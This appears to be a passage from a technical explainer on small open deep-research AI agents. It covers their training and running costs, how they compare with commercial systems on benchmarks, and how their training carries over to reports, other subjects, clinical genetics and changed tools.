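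The change is even more striking in models without any deep research training. With keyword search, Qwen3-32B answered only 3.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. The newer Qwen3.5-4B has an eighth as many parameters, but its two sets of averages imply a score of about 25% on the same benchmark, also with keyword search.

Part of that difference must come from the test conditions, since Qwen3-32B couldn't open whole documents. But it also searched very little and stopped much too early.

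DR-Tulu2-4B can therefore be this small both because Alibaba made a 4-billion-parameter model that could already search fairly well and because Ai2 trained it to search much better. The same training might have achieved far less with a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025.

### What training costs

Training cost depends much more on the method than on model size. The table converts the published figures into GPU hours and prices them at an assumed $2 each.

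| Agent and stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearcher (30B-A3B), fine-tuning | 64 | $128 |
| DR Tulu (8B), fine-tuning | 136 | $272 |
| QUEST-35B, mid-training and fine-tuning | 4,608 | $9,216 |
| DR Tulu (8B), final reinforcement learning run | 27,000 | $54,000 |

The QUEST figure leaves out reinforcement learning, which used 32 H100 GPUs for 80 steps. DR Tulu's 27,000 GPU hours over 70 days equal only about 16 GPUs running constantly. A university group could plausibly afford 16 GPUs, but it would have to wait more than two months for the result.

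These figures cover only the training computation. Developers also pay for the teacher's rollouts, the tasks and rubrics that other models write, and failed experiments.

Memory can be a tighter limit than money, because training on a long rollout uses a lot of memory. Xie and colleagues split each rollout into "sessions" at the points where GPT-5-mini condensed the history, and trained on one session at a time. Their 23,920 fine-tuning rollouts became 51,764 sessions. This let them train on rollouts of more than 200,000 tokens using 16 H100s, which would otherwise have run out of memory.

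They also saved search results and web pages for reuse. When the agent sends a query that is the same as an earlier one, or close enough in meaning, the program returns the stored results. This saves fees and time, but the agent will sometimes receive results for a slightly different question from the one it asked.

### What running the agent costs

A 4-billion-parameter agent can run on an ordinary gaming computer. Local Model Watch lists the DR-Tulu2-4B file at 8.5 gigabytes and estimates that running it takes 10.1 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a 12-gigabyte graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 3060. The estimate adds only a fifth of the file size for working memory, so a full 128,000-token context window may need more.

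At the same precision of about two bytes per parameter, Tongyi DeepResearch needs 61 gigabytes for its parameters alone, which fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre card. Qwen3.5-397B needs 794 gigabytes, or at least ten such cards. Lower precision would reduce all these figures. DR-Tulu2-4B's Apache 2.0 licence also allows commercial use, so a company could install the model on its own machines without paying Ai2.

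The price per question is less certain. Shao and colleagues put DR Tulu's at about a fifth of a cent, nearly a thousand times less than the $1.80 for OpenAI's deep research. But the $1.80 is the price of a 2025 product, and at $1 per thousand searches, a fifth of a cent would pay for only about two. An agent that makes 100 searches on a hard question would spend 10 cents on search fees, however small the model.

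Ai2's newer chart of accuracy against cost includes much larger open models, such as Qwen3.5-397B, and covers prices up to about 25 cents per question. Someone who asks a hundred questions a month would save at most about $25 a month by choosing a small agent over Qwen3.5-397B. The saving matters for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of questions, but for other users privacy may be the better reason to choose a small agent.

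### The distance to the strongest systems

Developers of small open agents often describe them as matching or beating leading commercial systems. Xie and colleagues write that QUEST "approaches or even surpasses" closed agents. The result depends on which system QUEST is compared with. Those in the main comparison all date from 2025. OpenAI's deep research came out in February, GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The table gives QUEST-35B's discard-all scores for BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus.

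| Benchmark | QUEST-35B | OpenAI's deep research | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 64.6 | 51.5 | 59.9 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 69.5 | – | 71.7 | 83.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 30.7 | 28.0 | – | – |
| WideSearch | 60.6 | – | 54.0 | 76.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.2 | 26.6 | 35.2 | 43.2 |
| GAIA | 80.8 | 67.4 | 76.4 | – |
| DeepResearch Bench | 48.2 | 47.0 | – | 50.6 |
| LiveResearchBench | 68.2 | – | 73.1 | – |

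QUEST-35B scored higher than OpenAI's deep research on all five benchmarks where both have scores, and higher than GPT-5 on four of six. It scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on all five benchmarks they share, by an average of 8 points. So the claim holds for the products of early 2025 but not for the best model available at the end of that year.

In a more recent comparison, DR-Tulu2-4B averages 49.3, only 2.7 points below GPT-5 but 18.6 below GPT-6.1-sol, a newer OpenAI model. GPT-6.1-sol is the strongest system in the published table, but other companies may have stronger ones, so the gap to the best system may be larger than 18.6 points.

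The gap may have grown. In the same tests, Tongyi DeepResearch, from autumn 2025, is 12.4 points behind GPT-5, which came out a few months earlier. The best small open agent has since improved by 9.7 points and OpenAI's model by 15.9. Ai2's set-up may understate what Tongyi DeepResearch can do, in which case the earlier gap was even smaller. But the best small open agent also became much smaller in size over the same period, and a 30-billion-parameter agent with DR Tulu 2's training might have kept up better.

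On BrowseComp alone, the gap between the models depends heavily on how the agents manage their context. With the discard-all strategy, the much larger Beam model scores 76.8%, which is 12.2 points above QUEST-35B with the same strategy. It is 32.2 points above DR-Tulu2-4B without discard-all, though that model might also gain from it.

For reports, the best evidence about newer products is Xie and colleagues' human ranking, which put QUEST behind OpenAI's and Google's systems. OpenAI's system ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting, and Google's ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both companies have other models or settings that use more computation per answer, so a comparison with their strongest systems might have shown a larger gap.

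## How far does the training carry over to other tasks?

People will use small agents for tasks the agents weren't trained on. An agent trained to find one-line answers may have to write a report, and one trained on scientific papers may have to read company accounts. Researchers have tested several such changes and found that some skills carried over well, but a few agents trained on short answers wrote worse reports than an untrained model.

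### From short answers to reports

Shao and colleagues used the same four report benchmarks to test DR Tulu and five agents trained mainly on short answers. They also tested two untrained models with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, listed in the table as plain retrieval. The last column of the table leaves out ScholarQA-CS2, where the five agents lose half the marks because they don't cite sources.

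| System | Base model | Average of four benchmarks | Average without ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-7B | Qwen2.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-7B | Qwen2.5 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| WebThinker-32B | QwQ-32B | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Qwen3-8B | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Untrained, plain retrieval | Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Untrained, plain retrieval | QwQ-32B | 41.9 | 41.9 |

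ASearcher and Search-R1 have even lower averages without ScholarQA-CS2, so missing citations don't explain their poor results. Their older base models may explain part of it. The comparison has no score for a Qwen2.5 model without search training, so we can't tell whether the training made these agents worse at writing reports or their base models were already bad at it.

WebExplorer-8B allows a fairer test because it started from Qwen3-8B, the same model as DR Tulu. On the three benchmarks other than ScholarQA-CS2, it averaged 9.8 points more than the original Qwen3-8B with plain retrieval. It was only 3.5 points behind the supervised fine-tuned version of DR Tulu, even though that version's training examples included reports. Training on short answers can therefore improve reports a good deal. Practice on reports still helped more in the end. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average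 on the same benchmarks to 58.0, 12.9 points above WebExplorer.

The procedure an agent follows also affects its reports. WebThinker scored 13.0 points below its own base model with plain retrieval. But when it followed its developers' fixed procedure for writing reports, it averaged 50.2, compared with 48.1 for untrained QwQ-32B using the same procedure. Training had not removed the model's ability to write good reports, but its usual way of working didn't lead it to do so.

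The reward is another likely cause. Search-R1's exact-match reward discourages any explanation in the answer. An agent that has learned to stop at "28 metres" is unlikely to write several pages about the lighthouse. A judge model can reward the same answer inside a longer explanation.

### Does the reward affect later reports?

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the reward more directly. They fine-tuned a 4B and a 30B-A3B model on 832 short-answer rollouts from GLM-4.6, a larger open-weight model. They then trained copies of each on the same 2,234 short-answer questions with three different rewards. Finally, they had all the agents write reports for DeepResearch Bench, which they had not been directly trained to do.

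| Training | 4B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO, reward for the answer alone | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| E-GRPO, partial credit for wrong answers | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| C-GRPO, extra credit for cited evidence | 37.5 | 42.0 |

E-GRPO gives partial credit to a rollout with a wrong answer if it found some of the people, places or things that the question leaves unnamed. On the lighthouse question, an agent that found Skarvik but gave the wrong height would still get partial credit. C-GRPO gives its extra credit only to correct rollouts.

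An answer-only reward improved the reports by 1.0 point for the small model and 1.8 for the large one. C-GRPO, which also rewards evidence, improved them by 3.7 and 4.5 points. Training on short answers therefore helped a little by itself, but most of the improvement with C-GRPO came from rewarding the evidence too.

C-GRPO may carry over to report writing because the two tasks require much the same work. To earn the full reward, an agent has to check every clue and explain how the clues lead to the answer. A good report on the lighthouse lamps similarly has to cover several considerations and connect them to a recommendation. Consistent with this, C-GRPO raised the larger model's scores by 7.0 points for insight and 5.5 for comprehensiveness, but by only 1.7 for instruction-following.

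DeepResearch Bench has only 100 tasks, so a one-point difference between two methods means little. C-GRPO's advantage over GRPO is more convincing because it appears at both model sizes and on all four qualities. E-GRPO's effect is much less clear because it helped the small model but hurt the large one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that short-answer questions can effectively replace report tasks in training, because both require long searches, but the scores support a weaker conclusion. The 30B-A3B agent scored 42.0, above Tongyi DeepResearch's 40.5 in the same comparison but below the 45.4 that Shao and colleagues report for the smaller DR Tulu, which trained on reports. Short-answer questions are still useful when a developer can't afford to write and score thousands of report tasks.

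C-GRPO itself is harder to use on reports, because a request for a report leaves many requirements unstated. A person or another model has to decide, for example, that a report on lighthouse lamps should cover the historic lens.

### From reports to short answers

DR Tulu provides a test in the other direction, because its reinforcement learning used only report questions. Shao and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts; 2WikiMultiHopQA, which asks multi-hop questions; and WebWalkerQA, which requires following links through websites. All three rows in the table use DR Tulu's search tools.

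| Model | SimpleQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | WebWalkerQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 70.5 | 44.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| After fine-tuning on both kinds of task | 75.5 | 66.5 | 31.9 | 58.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reports | 75.9 | 68.9 | 39.0 | 61.3 |

Training on reports raised the short-answer average by 3.3 points, mostly because of a 7.1-point rise on WebWalkerQA. The 0.4-point rise on SimpleQA is well within chance for the sample of 1,000 questions that Shao and colleagues used. This pattern makes sense if practising reports mainly improved the agent's ability to explore pages, which is little use for answering a question about a single fact.

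Some of the fine-tuning examples came from a collection related to WebWalkerQA, so reinforcement learning built on short-answer skills the agent already had. The results don't show that an agent trained only on reports would learn to answer briefly.

The gain may also depend on when training stops. These results appear to come from an early version of DR Tulu, after 1,000 of the full run's 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. None of the three benchmarks is as hard as BrowseComp, so they provide little evidence about searches that take dozens of steps.

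An agent that handles both kinds of task also has to recognise which kind it has been given. Shao and colleagues report that systems with a fixed procedure for writing reports often apply it to simple factual questions as well. WebThinker's procedure therefore helps with reports but creates a problem for simple questions. DR Tulu chooses its searches and the structure of its answer based on the prompt, so the same agent can give the height of a lighthouse or survey the research on lighthouse lamps.

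### From one subject to another

Training an agent on one subject doesn't necessarily improve its work on others. When Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu for 500 steps on scientific questions alone, nearly all the improvement was on ScholarQA-CS2, which also consists of scientific questions. The agent may have learned to meet the demands of a scientific survey, such as frequent citations, more than it learned to do research in general.

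DR Tulu 2's results are more encouraging. Chen, Faria and colleagues report that the agent's average score kept rising as they trained it on science and finance in sequence, with gains on benchmarks both within and outside those subjects. The finished agent scored 57.8% on FinSearchComp and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research, which covers scientific research problems.

Some skills could plausibly help across all these subjects. An agent that practises on company filings has to find one figure in a long document and check which year it belongs to. Finding a tower's height in a register that also lists the height of the lamp takes the same care. DR Tulu 2 also had much longer training attempts than the original DR Tulu, which gave it more practice at revising failed searches.

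But each new subject also brought more training, and more training on the first subject might have raised the average too. A fair test would train two copies of the agent for the same number of extra steps, one on a new subject and one on the old subject. If only the copy trained on the new subject improved on unrelated benchmarks, the variety of subjects would be the likely cause.

Ai2 also reports that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent's performance on a new deep research task. This is plausible because an agent that already knows how to search only has to learn what is different about the new task. With the coastal records, for example, it might learn that repair bills give the date of a storm more reliably than newspaper stories.

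An organisation with its own archive could manage to produce 100 training questions, especially as DR-Anything can generate them. It also needs separate questions to test whether the training worked, and would need more than 100 of those to detect a small improvement reliably.

### Training on company filings

*Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined transfer between subjects in more detail. Its 20-billion-parameter agent only finds documents, and another model writes the answer. The agent is named after its harness, the program around a model that carries out its tool calls.

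Most harnesses simply add each search result to the text so far. The one that Jiang and colleagues built also keeps organised records:

- all the documents the agent has found, with duplicates removed
- a shortlist of up to 30 documents, each with a label for its importance
- the claims the agent has checked and the result of each check
- names and dates that appear in more than one document

In the lighthouse search, the last of these records might show that "Skarvik" appears in the obituary, on the tourist site and in the register of lights, so the agent could connect the three without rereading them. The harness also puts the first search's top eight results on the shortlist, which gives the agent a list to improve from the start. The model still decides what to search for, which documents to keep, what to check and when to stop.

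Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 899 rollouts by GPT-5.4. These covered BrowseComp-Plus, general web questions, patents, and company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 3,453 questions, all about SEC filings. They tested on four benchmarks of the same kinds as the fine-tuning examples and four that neither training stage had used, including HotpotQA.

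Jiang and colleagues compared Harness-1 with Context-1, an earlier 20-billion-parameter search agent, by the share of relevant documents on the final shortlist. Harness-1 led by about 8 points on the familiar benchmarks and by 17 on the new ones. They argue that if Harness-1 had only learned the habits of its training subjects, its lead should have been smaller on new tasks. They conclude that it learned general operations, such as checking a claim before promoting a document.

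The comparison looks different with other agents. The table gives averages calculated from Jiang and colleagues' results. "Found" is the percentage of relevant documents that appeared at any point in the search, and "kept" is the percentage on the final shortlist. "Familiar" and "new" are relative to Harness-1's training.

| Agent | Familiar: found | Familiar: kept | New: found | New: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
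| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 43.8 | 20.2 | 74.2 | 32.2 |
| Context-1 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 57.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 59.8 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 68.6 |
| Harness-1 | 79.9 | 71.3 | 81.5 | 74.8 |

Harness-1 scored 16.6 points higher than Tongyi DeepResearch on the familiar benchmarks but only 6.2 points higher on the new ones. Its gain over its own base model was also larger on the familiar benchmarks, at 51.0 points compared with 42.6 on the new ones. The larger lead over Context-1 on new tasks therefore reflects Context-1's weaknesses as much as Harness-1's ability to generalise.

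Even so, a gain of 42.6 points on unfamiliar benchmarks is large, and the table shows that it came mainly from choosing the right documents to keep. The untrained model already found 74.2% of the relevant documents in those benchmarks but kept fewer than half of them. Harness-1 found only 7.3 points more, but it kept nearly all the relevant ones it found. On the familiar benchmarks, its gain in finding relevant documents was much larger, at 36.1 points, though the untrained model had left more room for improvement there.

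These figures can't show how much of the transfer came from reinforcement learning on company filings, because the fine-tuning examples covered four subjects and the new harness also helps without any training. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the harness adds about 4 points with the same model. Tongyi DeepResearch was also at some disadvantage because its developers trained it to give answers, not to produce a shortlist. Jiang and colleagues had to make one for it by ranking the documents it returned.

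The reward affected which habits the agent developed. In one run, Jiang and colleagues left out a small bonus for using several kinds of tool. The agent then searched more and more but neglected to sort and check what it found. The share of relevant documents it kept levelled off at about 53%, compared with 60% in the run with the bonus. Reinforcement learning without the bonus had weakened the agent's sorting and checking, the skill that contributed most to the results on new tasks.

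### A test in clinical genetics

The benchmarks so far use questions that researchers collected or generated for testing. Shao and colleagues also worked with medical experts on GeneticDiseasesQA, a task from the diagnosis of rare diseases. It has 47 questions about 24 disease-causing variants, or changes in a gene. The agent has to explain what a variant does, how it causes disease and what evidence there is about possible treatments. The evidence is spread over biological databases, research papers and reports on individual patients.

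Shao and colleagues scored the reports in four ways:

- **Final answer:** the share of facts identified by the experts that the report includes.
- **Evidence support:** the share of cited claims that the source fully supports.
- **Evidence quality:** whether the report provides the type of evidence the question asks for.
- **Evidence synthesis:** whether the report explains how several sources relate to one another.

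DR Tulu did substantially better than untrained Qwen3-8B on all four measures. It also included more of the experts' facts than Ai2 ScholarQA, a system that uses a Claude model in a fixed procedure for reviewing scientific papers. Systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro included even more, but DR Tulu was competitive with them on the three evidence measures.

The skills from DR Tulu's general training clearly helped with this specialised work. But strong evidence scores can't make up for missing facts, because they cover only the claims that a report makes and cites. A report could have perfect citations and still omit the one study that rules out a treatment, which would matter more to a doctor than the quality of the other citations.

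The test is also small, with only 47 questions, many of them about the same variants. Shao and colleagues ran DR Tulu ten times and the commercial systems three times, which reduces the effect of luck in any one run but doesn't add new questions. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, even if the questions were unrelated.

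The evidence measures may also not be fully comparable across systems. DR Tulu cites a specific passage, but some other systems give only a web address, so Shao and colleagues downloaded the whole page and checked the claim against it. A long page is more likely to contain support for a claim, but a page that doesn't download properly could make a good citation look bad. The researchers left out systems without traceable citations, so the test doesn't show how the other open agents would have done on the medical facts.

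Shao and colleagues describe DR Tulu as primarily a research system and call for expert oversight when the stakes are high. The results support that advice. A specialist could use the agent to gather and organise evidence but would still have to look for what it missed.

### Changing the tools

DR Tulu chooses among a general web search, a search of scientific papers and a page reader without separate instructions for each benchmark, and its choices vary with the task. It used the paper search for 90% of its tool calls on ScholarQA-CS2. On DeepResearch Bench, which covers more general subjects, web search and page reading made up about 55%. Web search was its main tool for health questions and for the single-fact questions in SimpleQA.

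This shows that the agent can match familiar tools to different questions. It also helps explain why DR Tulu costs so little to run. Because the paper search is free, Shao and colleagues' figure for the cost of its tools on ScholarQA-CS2 is only $0.00008 per question. If someone mostly asked about news or products, the agent would use paid web searches more often, and each question would cost more than that.

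Replacing the service behind a tool seems to cause few problems. DR Tulu used one page reader in training and another in the tests. During training, the program truncated long pages, but in the tests Qwen3-8B summarised them. Shao and colleagues found that changing the page reader made very little difference. The agent also kept improving during extended training with a tool that consistently returned errors.

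Removing a tool can disrupt an agent more than replacing it. QUEST's fine-tuned model, for example, kept calling tools that weren't available on BrowseComp-Plus. An agent can use a new page reader the way it used the old one, because the same request returns much the same kind of text, but without a page reader it has to find another way to get the information.

Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by switching off parts of Harness-1's harness without retraining the agent. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, most effects were modest. The share of relevant documents on the shortlist fell by about 4% of its original value without the importance labels, and by about 3% when the claim-checking tool stopped working. It rose by 4.6% without one of the duplicate filters, because that filter had sometimes removed a relevant document that closely resembled another.

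With all the new features switched off, the agent kept 51.3% of the relevant documents, down from 58.4%. Context-1, the earlier agent, kept 50.0% on the full benchmark. The new agent therefore retained most of its ability without the records it had trained with, but lost almost all of its advantage over Context-1.

On questions that the agent could no longer solve after losing one feature, it also searched more but opened documents and checked claims much less often. It seems to have learned to use the records as prompts for the next step. Without them, it tends to search again, which is less useful when the right document is already among its results. A developer who moves a trained agent into a different harness should therefore test it there first, even if the search engine and documents stay the same.

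### Reasoning and other abilities

Search training could also weaken abilities that it doesn't exercise. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered QUEST-35B's scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* found that reinforcement learning left DR Tulu's average on agent tasks and expert reasoning almost unchanged.

Neither result suggests serious damage, but both come from tests that combine reasoning with other skills. A lower score on Humanity's Last Exam could mean the agent reasons less well, or that it searches when it should work the problem out. Testing the agent on mathematics and logic problems before and after training, with all tools switched off, would show whether its reasoning had changed. A second test with the tools available would show whether the agent avoids searches that won't help.
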